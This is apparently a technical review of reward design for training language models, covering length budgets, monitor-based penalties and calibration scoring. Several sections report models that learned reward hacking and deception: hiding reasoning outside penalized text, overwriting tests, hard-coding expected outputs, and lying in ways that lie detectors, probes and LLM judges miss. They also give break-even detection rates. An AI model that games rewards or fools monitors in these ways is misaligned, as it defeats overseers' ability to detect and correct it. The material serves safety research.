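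To avoid treating long correct answers as wrong, Liu, Zhou and colleagues replaced the cut-off with a bonus of 0.5 for correct answers within a target length. Long correct answers still earned their normal score, so training can favour them over wrong ones even when every attempt is too long. The bonus is equivalent to a threshold penalty of 0.5 on long correct answers. It gave a better trade-off between accuracy and length than the cut-off did.

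A threshold can also stop working because too many attempts satisfy it. In one version of the training in *HMPO* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), correct answers under 12,000 tokens got full marks and all other answers got zero. The average length stalled at about 14,000 tokens. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the many responses that already met the limit, which left the algorithm nothing more to improve.

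They then replaced the fixed limit with the median length of the correct attempts at each question. The limit fell as the model's answers got shorter, and the average length dropped from about 16,000 tokens to 4,000. In otherwise matching versions, the moving limit cut the length of test answers by 42.5% and the fixed one by 12.4%. Average accuracy was 81.2% with the moving limit and 82.1% with the fixed one.

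But a moving limit has no natural stopping point, because some correct answers will always be longer than the median. In the main version of the method, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell sharply after about 20 training steps, once the answers had lost essential reasoning. Zheng and colleagues therefore stopped training early.

### Lengths far below the limit

In an early version of the training that Liu, Dong and colleagues tried, the average response settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the 4,000-token limit. An agent that wanted to use as much of its allowance as possible would instead bunch just below a threshold, as some taxpayers and drivers do.

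The hard questions gave almost no training signal at first. Later, the model answered nearly 40% of questions correctly on all 16 attempts, mostly easy ones with short answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that the model overfitted to the easy questions and never learned to use the rest of its length allowance. When they removed questions on which every attempt had scored the same, the average length fell quickly at first, then rose again as the model made fuller use of the limit. The same threshold therefore produced different behaviour depending on which questions the algorithm learned from.

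Liu, Zhou and colleagues also found average lengths far below the limit. After training with limits of 8,192, 6,144 and 4,096 tokens, their model's test answers averaged 2,915, 2,009 and 1,646 tokens respectively, down from 10,177 before training.

Averages can't rule out bunching, however. If a quarter of responses had 3,900 tokens and the rest had 1,370, the average would be about 2,000 even though many responses were just under a 4,000-token limit. The AppWorld results give some indication that agents move closer to the limit on hard tasks. Under step and token budgets, agents generally used more when the budget was larger, most clearly on hard tasks. Under budgets for calls to apps, the size of the budget made little difference, and the number of calls depended mainly on the difficulty of the task. To measure bunching properly, researchers would need to count responses in narrow bands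 of length, as economists do with tax returns.

Training a model to be shorter than its other attempts is riskier than training it to stay under a fixed limit. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested a penalty that compared the length of each correct response with the average for its group of attempts. The model learned to give overly short answers, especially to simple questions, and its accuracy at first fell while its score rose.

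If developers want a particular length, they can penalize deviations in both directions. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a training run spread across computers around the world, used the score

task score − α·|target length − actual length|,

where α sets the weight of the penalty. The prompt asked the model to think for a given number of tokens, such as 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000. Unlike a budget, this penalty makes an answer that is 500 tokens too short as costly as one that is 500 too long, so unused tokens bring no advantage. The formula also has no cap.

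### Moving the reasoning outside the penalized section

Exact counting doesn't help if the program counts only part of the violation. Many models write their reasoning in a marked section before the final answer. Researchers at Qualcomm wanted to shorten this reasoning so that a model could run on a phone (Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*). When they penalized only the tokens in the marked section, the model learned to end the section early and continue its long reasoning in the final answer. This lowered the penalty without reducing the amount of text the phone would have to generate.

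The model moved its reasoning to where the penalty didn't apply, though a human reader could still see it. The companies in Ecuador did something similar when they declared more revenue under pressure from the tax authority and then claimed extra costs.

Bondarenko and colleagues fixed the problem by counting the whole response. Their final rule multiplies the score for a correct answer by a factor that falls linearly from 1 to 0 across a margin around the budget. With a budget of 3,000 tokens and a margin of 20% on each side, the factor is 1 up to 2,400 tokens, 0.5 at 3,000 and 0 from 3,600. A wrong answer scores zero at any length, so the model gains nothing by being brief and wrong. Like Gate, the rule is flat beyond the margin, but unlike Gate, it removes the benefit of continuing.

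A related loophole can appear when a model chooses between a "thinking" mode and a "non-thinking" mode that uses less compute. If the score depends on which mode the model selects, it can select non-thinking mode and reason at length anyway. To address this, *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) sets a length limit for non-thinking responses to each question. A response over the limit scores −2 even if it is correct, while a wrong answer in thinking mode scores 0. The limit includes some slack, so that a response one token longer than average doesn't count as cheating.

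Both fixes still count only tokens. A model could in principle meet them by doing more work with each token, or in each step if the budget counts steps. The AppWorld agents that made more calls per step did something similar, but their prompt had recommended it.

### Learning the price of a violation

Choosing the size of a penalty by hand is difficult because the agent ignores the budget if the penalty is too low and gives up on tasks it could have solved if the penalty is too high. Constrained reinforcement learning instead sets a target level of violation and adjusts the penalty until the agent meets it. The adjustable penalty per unit of violation is called a Lagrange multiplier.

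*LACONIC* (2026) uses this method to control the length of a model's responses. The aim is to maximize the average task score while keeping the average length L at or below a budget B. The score for each response is

task score − λ(L − B)/B,

where λ is the price. If the average length is above the budget, the program raises λ, and if it is below, the program lowers λ. The penalty is linear in length, and only its slope changes during training.

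The constraint applies to the average, so a short response can make up for a long one. Suppose the budget is 1,000 tokens, an easy question takes 400 and a hard one takes 1,600. The average is 1,000, so the model meets the constraint even though it exceeds the budget by 60% on the hard question. It receives a bonus of 0.6λ for the easy question and a penalty of 0.6λ for the hard one. *LACONIC* allows this deliberately, because hard questions need more tokens and total computation is what matters. Averaging would be a mistake for violations that each do separate harm, such as deleting a user's files, because good behaviour in one task wouldn't undo the damage in another.

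Lamb and colleagues limit how often an agent goes over budget. In Rate and Dual, the target is at most 5% of attempts, and each budget has its own penalty. An agent therefore can't constantly go over on tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones, though it can still go over on some tasks and make up for it on others with the same budget.

Limiting how often an agent exceeds its budget allows different violations from limiting its average use. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts with a budget of 10 steps each. If 50 attempts use 5 steps and 50 use 15, the average is exactly 10, but half the attempts exceed the budget. If 95 use 10 steps and 5 use 40, the agent meets the 5% target, but the average is 11.5 and the few violations are large. Dual adds the linear penalty to address large violations, and its average gap was 2.92 points, compared with 7.46 for Rate. But the linear penalty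 stops growing at twice the budget, so it is no larger for an attempt with 40 steps than for one with 20.

The prices respond slowly. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the price at each budget starts at zero and changes at each update by 0.06 times the difference between the observed rate of overspending and 5%. If the agent overspends in half of its attempts, the price rises by 0.027 per update and takes about 19 updates to reach 0.5, the maximum for Dual. If the agent then stops overspending, the price falls by only 0.003 per update. Returning to zero would take about 167 updates, more than the 120 in the main training runs. Frequent overspending early in training can therefore leave a penalty in place long after the agent has improved.

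Capping the penalty ensures that an agent never scores less for solving a task over budget than for failing within budget. But once the penalty reaches the cap, the program can't raise it further if the agent still goes over budget, and the violation rate can stay above 5%. Lamb and colleagues therefore say that a strict budget still needs a hard cut-off when people use the agent.

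## Training experiments in which violations must be detected

Developers can penalize violations such as lying or rigging a test only when a monitor flags them, because a program can't count them reliably, as it can count tokens. A policy can then avoid penalties by breaking the rule less often or by evading the monitor more often. In several experiments, models learned to evade detection while still breaking the rule. This resembles the hiding that economists model, except that nobody weighs whether hiding is worthwhile. Training makes undetected violations more common because they score better than detected ones.

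In these experiments, the shape of a penalty describes how it changes with a monitor's suspicion score instead of with the size of the violation. A proportional penalty is small when an attempt looks slightly suspicious and large when it looks very suspicious, even if the violation itself is all or nothing.

### The detection rate at which honesty should pay

For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 situations in which a model has information it has a reason to conceal. In one, an executive asks an app's assistant about rumours of a problem, and the assistant has information showing that the app recommended unsuitable material to children. Each situation comes with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. A lie detector, here a probe on the model's activations, checks the answers. A truthful answer earns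 1, a lie that the detector misses earns 2, and a caught lie earns −1.

If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average reward for lying is

−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t.

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1. Lying earns less than that on average if the detector catches more than a third of lies. A detector that catches half should therefore be good enough, since lying would then earn only 0.5 on average.

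When Cundy and Gleave trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters using GRPO, the policies became mostly deceptive once the lie detector's true positive rate fell below roughly 70–75%. The trained policy's answers were deceptive 8% of the time with a detector that caught 95% of lies, and 93% of the time with one that caught 57%. A GPT-4o judge that agreed with human labels 91% of the time classified these answers, so some of the 8% may be misclassified, but that can't explain a difference this large.

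The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that the detector's true positive rate on the test lies will also hold for the lies the policy ends up telling. Suppose the detector catches 85% of one kind of lie, which makes up 80% of the test set, and 10% of a second kind, which makes up the rest. Overall, it catches 70%. A policy that picks its lies at random from this mix earns −0.1 on average, but one that tells only the second kind earns 1.7, well above the reward for honesty.

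A policy needs some signal that those lies score better in order to find them. In this experiment the signal came from a reward model, a second model trained on labelled examples to predict the scores. When the detector caught nearly every lie, the reward model had very few successful lies to learn from and couldn't learn what distinguished them. Cundy and Gleave suspect that this is why the policies stayed honest at high detection rates. A reward model trained on the exact scores, instead of on comparisons between pairs of answers, was better at distinguishing successful lies. With it, policies became honest only at detection rates above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model in the same analysis. A developer can't rely on a fixed safe detection rate, because the rate depends on how much the training process can learn about the detector's mistakes.

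The KL penalty, which kept the policy close to a reference model that rarely lied, also made a large difference. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies and a weak KL penalty, around 90% of the answers were lies that the detector missed. As Cundy and Gleave strengthened the KL penalty, the share of deceptive answers fell towards zero. With a detector that caught about 91%, the strength of the KL penalty mattered much less. The method depends on having an honest reference model, and a strong KL penalty also limits how much the policy can learn about the task.

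The other choice was whether the model learned from its own answers. In GRPO, which is on-policy, the model writes new answers during training and receives a score for each. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which is off-policy, it learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, each labelled with the preferred one. Policies trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates, and their lying increased gradually as the detector got worse. They learned that the labels sometimes favoured lies, but they could not try different lies during training and be rewarded for the ones that worked. The drivers near Prague who never found the secret speeding cutoff were in a similar position, because they had stopped experimenting. However, DPO usually produces a less capable model than on-policy training.

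The deceptive GRPO policies also responded to the detector's cut-off much as taxpayers respond to a notch. Almost all of their answers scored below the cut-off used in training, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower cut-off would have caught many of these lies but also flagged more truthful answers. This suggests that developers should keep at least one test of the finished model separate from the rule used to train it.

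### Random errors and exploitable errors

Wong and colleagues directly tested whether it matters what kind of mistakes a monitor makes. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the coding problems described earlier, in which the model can redefine the function that runs the tests. They ran each setting ten times, with random seeds that changed the order of the problems. A program earns 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests, so an undetected hack earns 3.5. The standard penalty is 3 points. With no monitor, hacks came to outnumber correct solutions in all ten runs.

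Let t be the share of hacks that the monitor flags, q the share of innocent answers that it flags by mistake, and s the share of honest attempts that solve the problem. With the standard penalty, a hack earns 3.5 − 3t on average and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3q. Honesty pays better when

t − q > 1 − s.

The left side is also the factor by which mistaken verdicts weaken deterrence in Polinsky and Shavell's formula for courts. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking typically began to rise sharply, so t − q had to exceed 0.65. The table compares simulated monitors, which make mistakes at random, with the two main real monitors, measured on held-out answers before training.

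| Monitor | Hacks flagged (t) | Innocent answers flagged (q) | t − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Simulated, 50% accurate | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Probe | 51% | 10% | 0.41 |
| LLM judge | 67% | 4% | 0.64 |

By this calculation, neither real monitor was good enough at the standard penalty, even against a policy that never learned to exploit its mistakes. The judge fell just short, while the probe missed by a wide margin. This helps explain why most runs with these monitors still hacked, and it means that exploitable errors can't be the only reason.

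The simulated monitor with 70% accuracy had about the same t − q as the probe and a much lower one than the judge, yet it suppressed hacking and preserved the policy's ability to solve problems at least as well as either. Its errors had no pattern for the policy to learn, whereas the judge's did, and the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training in the first three runs.

Replacing the judge after training wouldn't have solved the problem. Wong and colleagues gave the same answers to three other judges not used in training, and their accuracy had fallen by 30–34%. Either the judges share weaknesses, or a policy that learns to get past one judge can get past others too.

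A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how reliable it would be during training. The judges Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 both classified about 85% of the held-out answers correctly, but policies trained with the more capable GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting a judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

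The formula also implies that a less accurate monitor can be enough when problems are easier, because honest work then earns more. Wong and colleagues found less hacking on easier problems, with and without a monitor. On a set where the model initially solved 49% of problems instead of 20%, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended up hacking. Doubling the length of training barely changed this figure.

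The formula can't explain the result obtained without a monitor, because an unpenalized hack always earns the full 3.5, but the way GRPO compares attempts probably can. If one attempt in a group of 16 hacks and the others fail, the hack's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the group's mean. If eight of the others solve the problem honestly, the rewards for the hack and the eight honest solutions are each only 0.9 standard deviations above it.

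### Proportional penalties, threshold penalties and screening

Wong and colleagues applied their monitors in three ways. A proportional penalty is the monitor's score, between 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight. A threshold penalty subtracts the full weight from the reward of any attempt that scores above a cut-off and nothing from the rest. Screening drops flagged attempts from the training calculation, so they earn neither a reward nor a penalty.

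The next table shows the reward for four attempts with made-up monitor scores, using the real reward scale and a cut-off of 0.5.

| Attempt | Monitor's score | Proportional | Proportional, double weight | Threshold | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 0.10 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Honest but wrong | 0.30 | −0.4 | −1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Compiles but makes no real attempt | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
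| Hack | 0.80 | 1.1 | −1.3 | 0.5 | Dropped |

The proportional penalty affects every attempt, even those that don't hack. On a hard problem that no attempt in the group solves, it ranks a useless answer above an honest failure because the useless answer looks slightly less suspicious. The threshold penalty scores the two equally. The proportional penalty therefore gives the policy much more information about the monitor, much of it unrelated to hacking.

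Wong and colleagues define monitor reward dominance as the size of the monitor's penalty divided by the size of the rest of the reward, averaged over the first 20 training steps. If the penalty is typically 0.3 and the other rewards add up to 1, the dominance is 0.3. Hacking usually hasn't started during those 20 steps, so the measure mostly reflects how heavily the monitor penalizes honest work.

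Higher dominance went with less hacking (correlation −0.65). Light or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop hacking, which was worthwhile even without escaping detection. At half the standard weight, a hack caught by a threshold penalty still earns 2, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure.

However, higher dominance also went with more drift away from the probe. Drift is the change in the probe's score for the same text when the probe is applied to the trained model's activations instead of the original model's. A negative value means that the trained model's activations score as more innocent. The correlation between dominance and drift was −0.24, which is weak, so drift must also have depended heavily on other things. This correlation isn't directly comparable with the one for hacking, because it compares single runs, which are noisier than the whole settings compared for hacking.

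At double weight, 40% of the runs with a proportional penalty degenerated, meaning the policy stopped solving problems and produced worthless answers that the monitor didn't flag. At this weight, the average penalty early in training was nearly as large as the reward for a correct program, so the policy had more to gain from lowering its monitor score than from learning to code. Degeneration was rare elsewhere, with 12 cases in the study's 670 runs.

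Screening stopped the drift completely when the monitor was a probe. It didn't stop all the hacking, because the probe had missed some hacks from the start and training kept rewarding those. Screening didn't help when the monitor was a judge.

Screening is a weak deterrent under GRPO because a dropped attempt has no effect on the policy, while a hack that escapes detection strongly reinforces hacking. Unless the monitor catches every hack, training still makes hacking more likely on average, only more slowly. Penalizing the hacks it catches can make hacking less likely on average.

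Even when Wong and colleagues used the true answers to screen out every successful hack, four of the ten runs still ended up hacking. They had counted an attempt as a hack only if it replaced the tests and the program was also wrong. Attempts that failed to replace the tests, or replaced them but also solved the problem, stayed in the training data, so the policy kept trying to replace the tests and received no penalty for it. A threshold penalty has the same gap if it counts only successful attempts as violations.

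These experiments don't isolate the effect of the penalty's shape. At the same weight, a proportional penalty, a threshold penalty and screening also differ in how much pressure they put on the policy, and Wong and colleagues treat them as high, medium and low settings of that pressure. One way to separate shape from strength would be to compare a proportional penalty with a threshold penalty that has the same average on honest work and the same average on hacks.

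### Does a penalty always change what a probe reads?

A penalty on a probe's score can affect the policy in two ways. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, the training algorithm treats the score as a plain number and makes low-scoring answers less probable. The algorithm can instead work backwards through the probe and adjust the model's activations directly so that the same answer gets a lower score, which engineers call letting the gradient flow through the score.

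Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that penalties based on probes can suppress reward hacking while preserving honest performance. The original probe remained largely reliable when no gradient flowed through its score, but became much less reliable when one did. Even then, a new probe fitted to the trained model recovered most of the ability to monitor it.

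Wong and colleagues found drift even without that direct route. It typically appeared after hacking had become common, so it made the hacking harder to see but hadn't caused it. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they share the limited finding that blocking the gradient lowers the risk to a probe without removing it.

Drift can also occur in a run that looks like a complete success. In one run, Wong and colleagues set a probe to flag suspicious code very readily. No hacking appeared during the run, but the probe at first flagged about 60% of answers, all of them innocent. Over 400 steps, the policy learned to avoid these false alarms, and the flags fell to almost none. The probe also became much worse at detecting real hacks. When tested on a set of known hacks using the trained model's activations, it caught only 48% of them, down from 89%.

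### How large the penalty has to be

Jiang, Li and colleagues studied the size of the penalty more systematically in *HACKTRACE* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems where the model could see some of the test cases but not change them. A cheating solution recognizes those cases and prints the expected answers without solving the problem. The reward is

R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails, ψ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the weight. This is a proportional penalty.

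When the penalty weight λ is small, a caught cheat earns more reward than an honest failure. At λ = 0.5, the monitor gave cheating solutions an average score of 0.88 and failed attempts 0.16, so cheats earned 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 and failures earned −0.08. At λ = 1, the scores were 0.89 and 0.05, and cheats still earned more (0.11 against −0.05). With those scores, failures would earn more than cheats only if λ exceeded about 1.2. The comparison matters most on problems that the model can't solve honestly, and Jiang and colleagues deliberately included some with incorrect visible tests, which no honest solution can pass.

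The table shows the results on held-out problems during the first 120 training steps. The main monitor reads the model's activations while it writes code. The self-report probe shows the model the finished code, followed by a question about whether the model responded truthfully and the fixed answer "Yes", and reads the activations at that point. Because the model doesn't choose the answer, the probe's result isn't a confession.

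| Weight λ | Cheating, main monitor | Cheating, self-report probe | Honest passes, main monitor | Honest passes, self-report probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 81.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% | 28.5% |

Cheating is measured as a share of passing solutions, and honest passes as a share of all attempts. The largest penalty almost eliminated cheating and more than tripled honest passes. In runs without the impossible problems, a weight of 2 was enough to cut cheating to a few per cent with the main monitor. Weakening the KL penalty by a factor of 1,000 made no obvious difference at λ = 10, unlike in the lie-detector experiment. The KL penalty may matter little when the monitor catches nearly every violation and the penalty for cheating far exceeds the gain.

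Longer training made the effects of weak penalties harder to interpret. At λ = 1, cheating under the main monitor fell to zero by steps 260–360, but it rose to 51% under the self-report probe. At λ = 0.5 the order was reversed, and over steps 140–240, 95% of passing solutions cheated under the main monitor and 41% under the self-report probe. The main monitor gave cheats the higher scores and so should have deterred them more, and Jiang and colleagues have no explanation for why it didn't. With five to eight runs in each of these groups and very wide margins of error, the safest conclusion is that results near the break-even weight are unpredictable.

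A large weight doesn't make a monitor effective if the policy can learn to evade it. Jiang and colleagues also tried a simple classifier based on the words in the code, again with λ = 10. At first it scored a randomly chosen cheat higher than a randomly chosen honest solution 96% of the time. By step 240 it did so only 14% of the time, much worse than guessing, and 46% of passing training solutions over the later steps were cheats. The main monitor, which wasn't used in that training, still flagged 96% of these cheats. A different simple classifier, based on 22 features of the code, remained reliable over the same number of steps, so simplicity wasn't what made the first one fail.

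### When false alarms cost more than success is worth

A larger weight also increases the penalty on honest work when the monitor is wrong. At λ = 10, late in the first 120 steps, the self-report probe's penalty on honest solutions that passed the tests averaged 2 points. Passing earned only 1 point, so these solutions lost an average of 1 point overall.

Jiang and colleagues continued ten pairs of runs to step 360, and the policy trained under the self-report probe mostly stopped producing solutions. The share of its attempts that contained no solution rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360, while honest passes fell from 18.5% to 2.2%. Cheating was zero by then, so a developer who looked only at violations would have seen no problem. Under the main monitor, which penalized honest solutions by an average of 0.05 points, honest passes fell only from 24.3% to 21.8%.

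The large penalty was less to blame than the probe's training data, which wrongly labelled thousands of cheating attempts as innocent. When Jiang and colleagues trained a new self-report probe on corrected labels and used the same penalty weight, the policy was still passing honestly in 26% of attempts over steps 260–360 and cheating in 0.5%.

Another experiment kept the flawed probe but changed the penalty to 10 × max(0, ψ − 0.5), which is zero up to a score of 0.5 and then rises in a straight line. An honest solution with a score of 0.3 loses 3 points under the original penalty and none under this one. Over steps 260–360, honest passes were 17% of attempts, compared with 6% under the original penalty. Cheating was 5% of passing solutions, compared with 0.6%, although with only six runs the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to 14%.

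This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing the penalty's shape, and it suggests that exempting low levels of suspicion protects honest work but weakens deterrence somewhat. But the change also halved the maximum penalty, from 10 to 5, so the lower maximum may explain part of the result.

### Better monitors, other tasks and larger models

Wong and colleagues used lessons from the coding problems to redesign the monitors for two other tasks. They flagged more answers, replaced some of the hardest problems with easier ones, switched to a stronger judge, and used screening instead of penalties with probes.

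In the first task, the model answers patients' medical questions. Agreeing with a doctor's reference answer earns 1, and agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion earns 0.5. The original probe had no effect on how often the model endorsed the patient's mistake. The redesigned version lowered the rate by 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, while reducing accuracy by only about 1 point.

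To do this, the probe flagged 75% of the bad answers and 48% of the good ones, up from 18% and 10%. So many false alarms would have been disastrous with a large penalty, but with screening they only left the model with fewer examples to learn from.

In the second task, the model writes short biographies and the reward gives too much weight to detail, so the model learns to invent facts. The redesigned judge lowered the rate of answers with invented facts by 86 percentage points, but the redesigned probe lowered it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of these answers in advance testing, but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking took hold. No method in the study eliminated reward hacking in every task without some loss of performance.

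It isn't clear how far these results apply to the largest models. Fel and colleagues trained models with up to 32 billion parameters, but the other three studies used models with 8 billion or fewer. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend in deception between 1 and 8 billion parameters, though they did find that lie detectors get more accurate as models grow. But a larger reward model may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses, which would raise the detection rate needed for honesty.

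The researchers also knew what each loophole was, so they could label violations and measure how many their monitors caught. Jiang and colleagues even told the model that recognizing the test cases counted as success. When they removed that permission, the model cheated in 0.9% of its attempts instead of about 22%. A developer who doesn't know what the violation will look like can't calculate t for it, so they can't tell whether a penalty is above the break-even point.

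## Training models to disclose errors and uncertainty

A developer who can't predict what a violation will look like may still be able to get the model to report it. A model sometimes has information about its own answer that no monitor has, such as how likely the answer is to be right or which instruction it ignored. Whether training produces honest reports depends on how it scores them.

### Why a linear penalty rewards exaggeration

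The simplest report is a probability. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about something and must state its confidence, q, as a number from 0 to 1. The grader compares q with the outcome, which is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and penalizes the difference. Under a linear penalty, the model loses 1 − q when it is right and q when it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

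0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q.

This is lowest at q = 1, so the model does best by claiming to be certain. If its chance of being right were below 50%, it would do best by reporting 0.

Squaring the difference gives the Brier score, which meteorologists devised for weather forecasts. The expected penalty becomes

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21,

which is lowest at q = 0.7, the honest report. For any true probability p, the same algebra gives (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest at q = p.

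Both penalties are 1 for a complete miss, so only their shape in between makes the difference. Each small increase in q has a 70% chance of lowering the penalty and a 30% chance of raising it. Under the linear penalty, the possible reduction and the possible increase are always the same size, so the expected penalty keeps falling until q reaches 1. Under the squared penalty, the reduction shrinks and the increase grows as q rises, and they balance at 0.7 when weighted by their probabilities.

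A convex penalty doesn't always reward honest reporting, though. If the grader cubes the difference, large misses matter so much more than small ones that the best report falls to about 0.6.

| Confidence reported | Linear | Squared | Cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

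A scoring rule is proper if the honest report has the best expected score. The two common proper rules are the Brier score and the log score. If a model gives probability q that its answer is right, its penalty under the log score is −ln(q) when the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. Unlike the Brier score, the log score has no upper limit, so a model that claims to be almost certain and is wrong can receive an arbitrarily large penalty.

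### Grading that makes guessing pay

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", and they don't require a probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why models keep stating plausible falsehoods. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average it scores slightly more than admitting ignorance, which scores zero. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

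"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but its rubric could still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing invented facts. Developers use these scores to choose training methods and model versions, so they can end up selecting models that guess even if nobody trains on the tests.

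The remedy is to penalize wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p)L

on average, and abstaining is worth 0. Answering is therefore better when p is above L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the grader needs to set

L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, one of 75% requires 3, and one of 90% requires 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) With a penalty of 3, an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and one with an 80% chance has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

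Graders can create the same incentive by giving t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. Both methods work as intended only if the grader recognizes right answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an exact-match test can reject a valid answer missing from the answer key. Suppose the penalty is 9 and the test rejects 5% of right answers. An answer with a 93% chance of being right then has only an 88% chance of being marked right, so the model should abstain even though its confidence is above the intended 90% threshold.

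### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that the same model could guess when errors matter little, as in a quiz, and abstain when they matter more, as in a hospital. They tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) with 4,326 factual questions and four leading models of late 2025. The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher. With a penalty of 1, stating it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, which is the score for never answering.

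One simple precaution was to have the model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. When the question didn't mention a scoring rule, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

Smaller open models respond less reliably to stated thresholds. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 27B used both its confidence and the stated threshold to decide when to abstain, but gave its confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence, in percentage points, offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), raising the stated threshold barely changed how often open models abstained. The paper suggests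 that whether abstaining earns a reward may matter more than the size of the reward.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with a fixed penalty for wrong answers teaches a model only one confidence threshold. A developer who later wants a more cautious model generally has to retrain it or switch to another. Putting the threshold in the prompt during training would avoid this, but earlier attempts had mixed success. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, one attempt left the model's decisions insensitive to the threshold, and in another, a single model trained on many penalties responded only weakly to them. The method in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, which trains on explicit confidence targets, allows fine control over the threshold and largely preserves the model's general abilities.

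A harsh penalty can also stop the model from answering at all, the problem named in the title of *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026). Early in training, a model might solve only 20% of the problems it attempts. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 3, each answer is worth 0.2 − 2.4 = −2.2 on average. Abstaining scores 0, so training pushes the model to abstain. Once it abstains on every attempt in a group, the scores are all the same and the algorithm can't learn from them. The model may then never learn to solve problems that were within its reach.

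### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give both an answer and a confidence, using the reward

correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q².

This reward is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A test could draw its threshold t at random after the model states its confidence, and count the answer only if the confidence is above t. If lenient thresholds are more likely than strict ones, in proportion to 1 − t, the model's average score is exactly the reward above. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this link in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

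The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect result by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Adding 1 point for a right answer removes this loophole. If the model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which grows with p.

If the Brier penalty counts double, a model can again earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 than by making an honest attempt. The deliberately wrong answer earns 0. An honest attempt with a probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. For example, if the model has a 30% chance of getting a question right, the expected reward is −0.12.

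Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They measured calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration gap, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration gap, other tasks |
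|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

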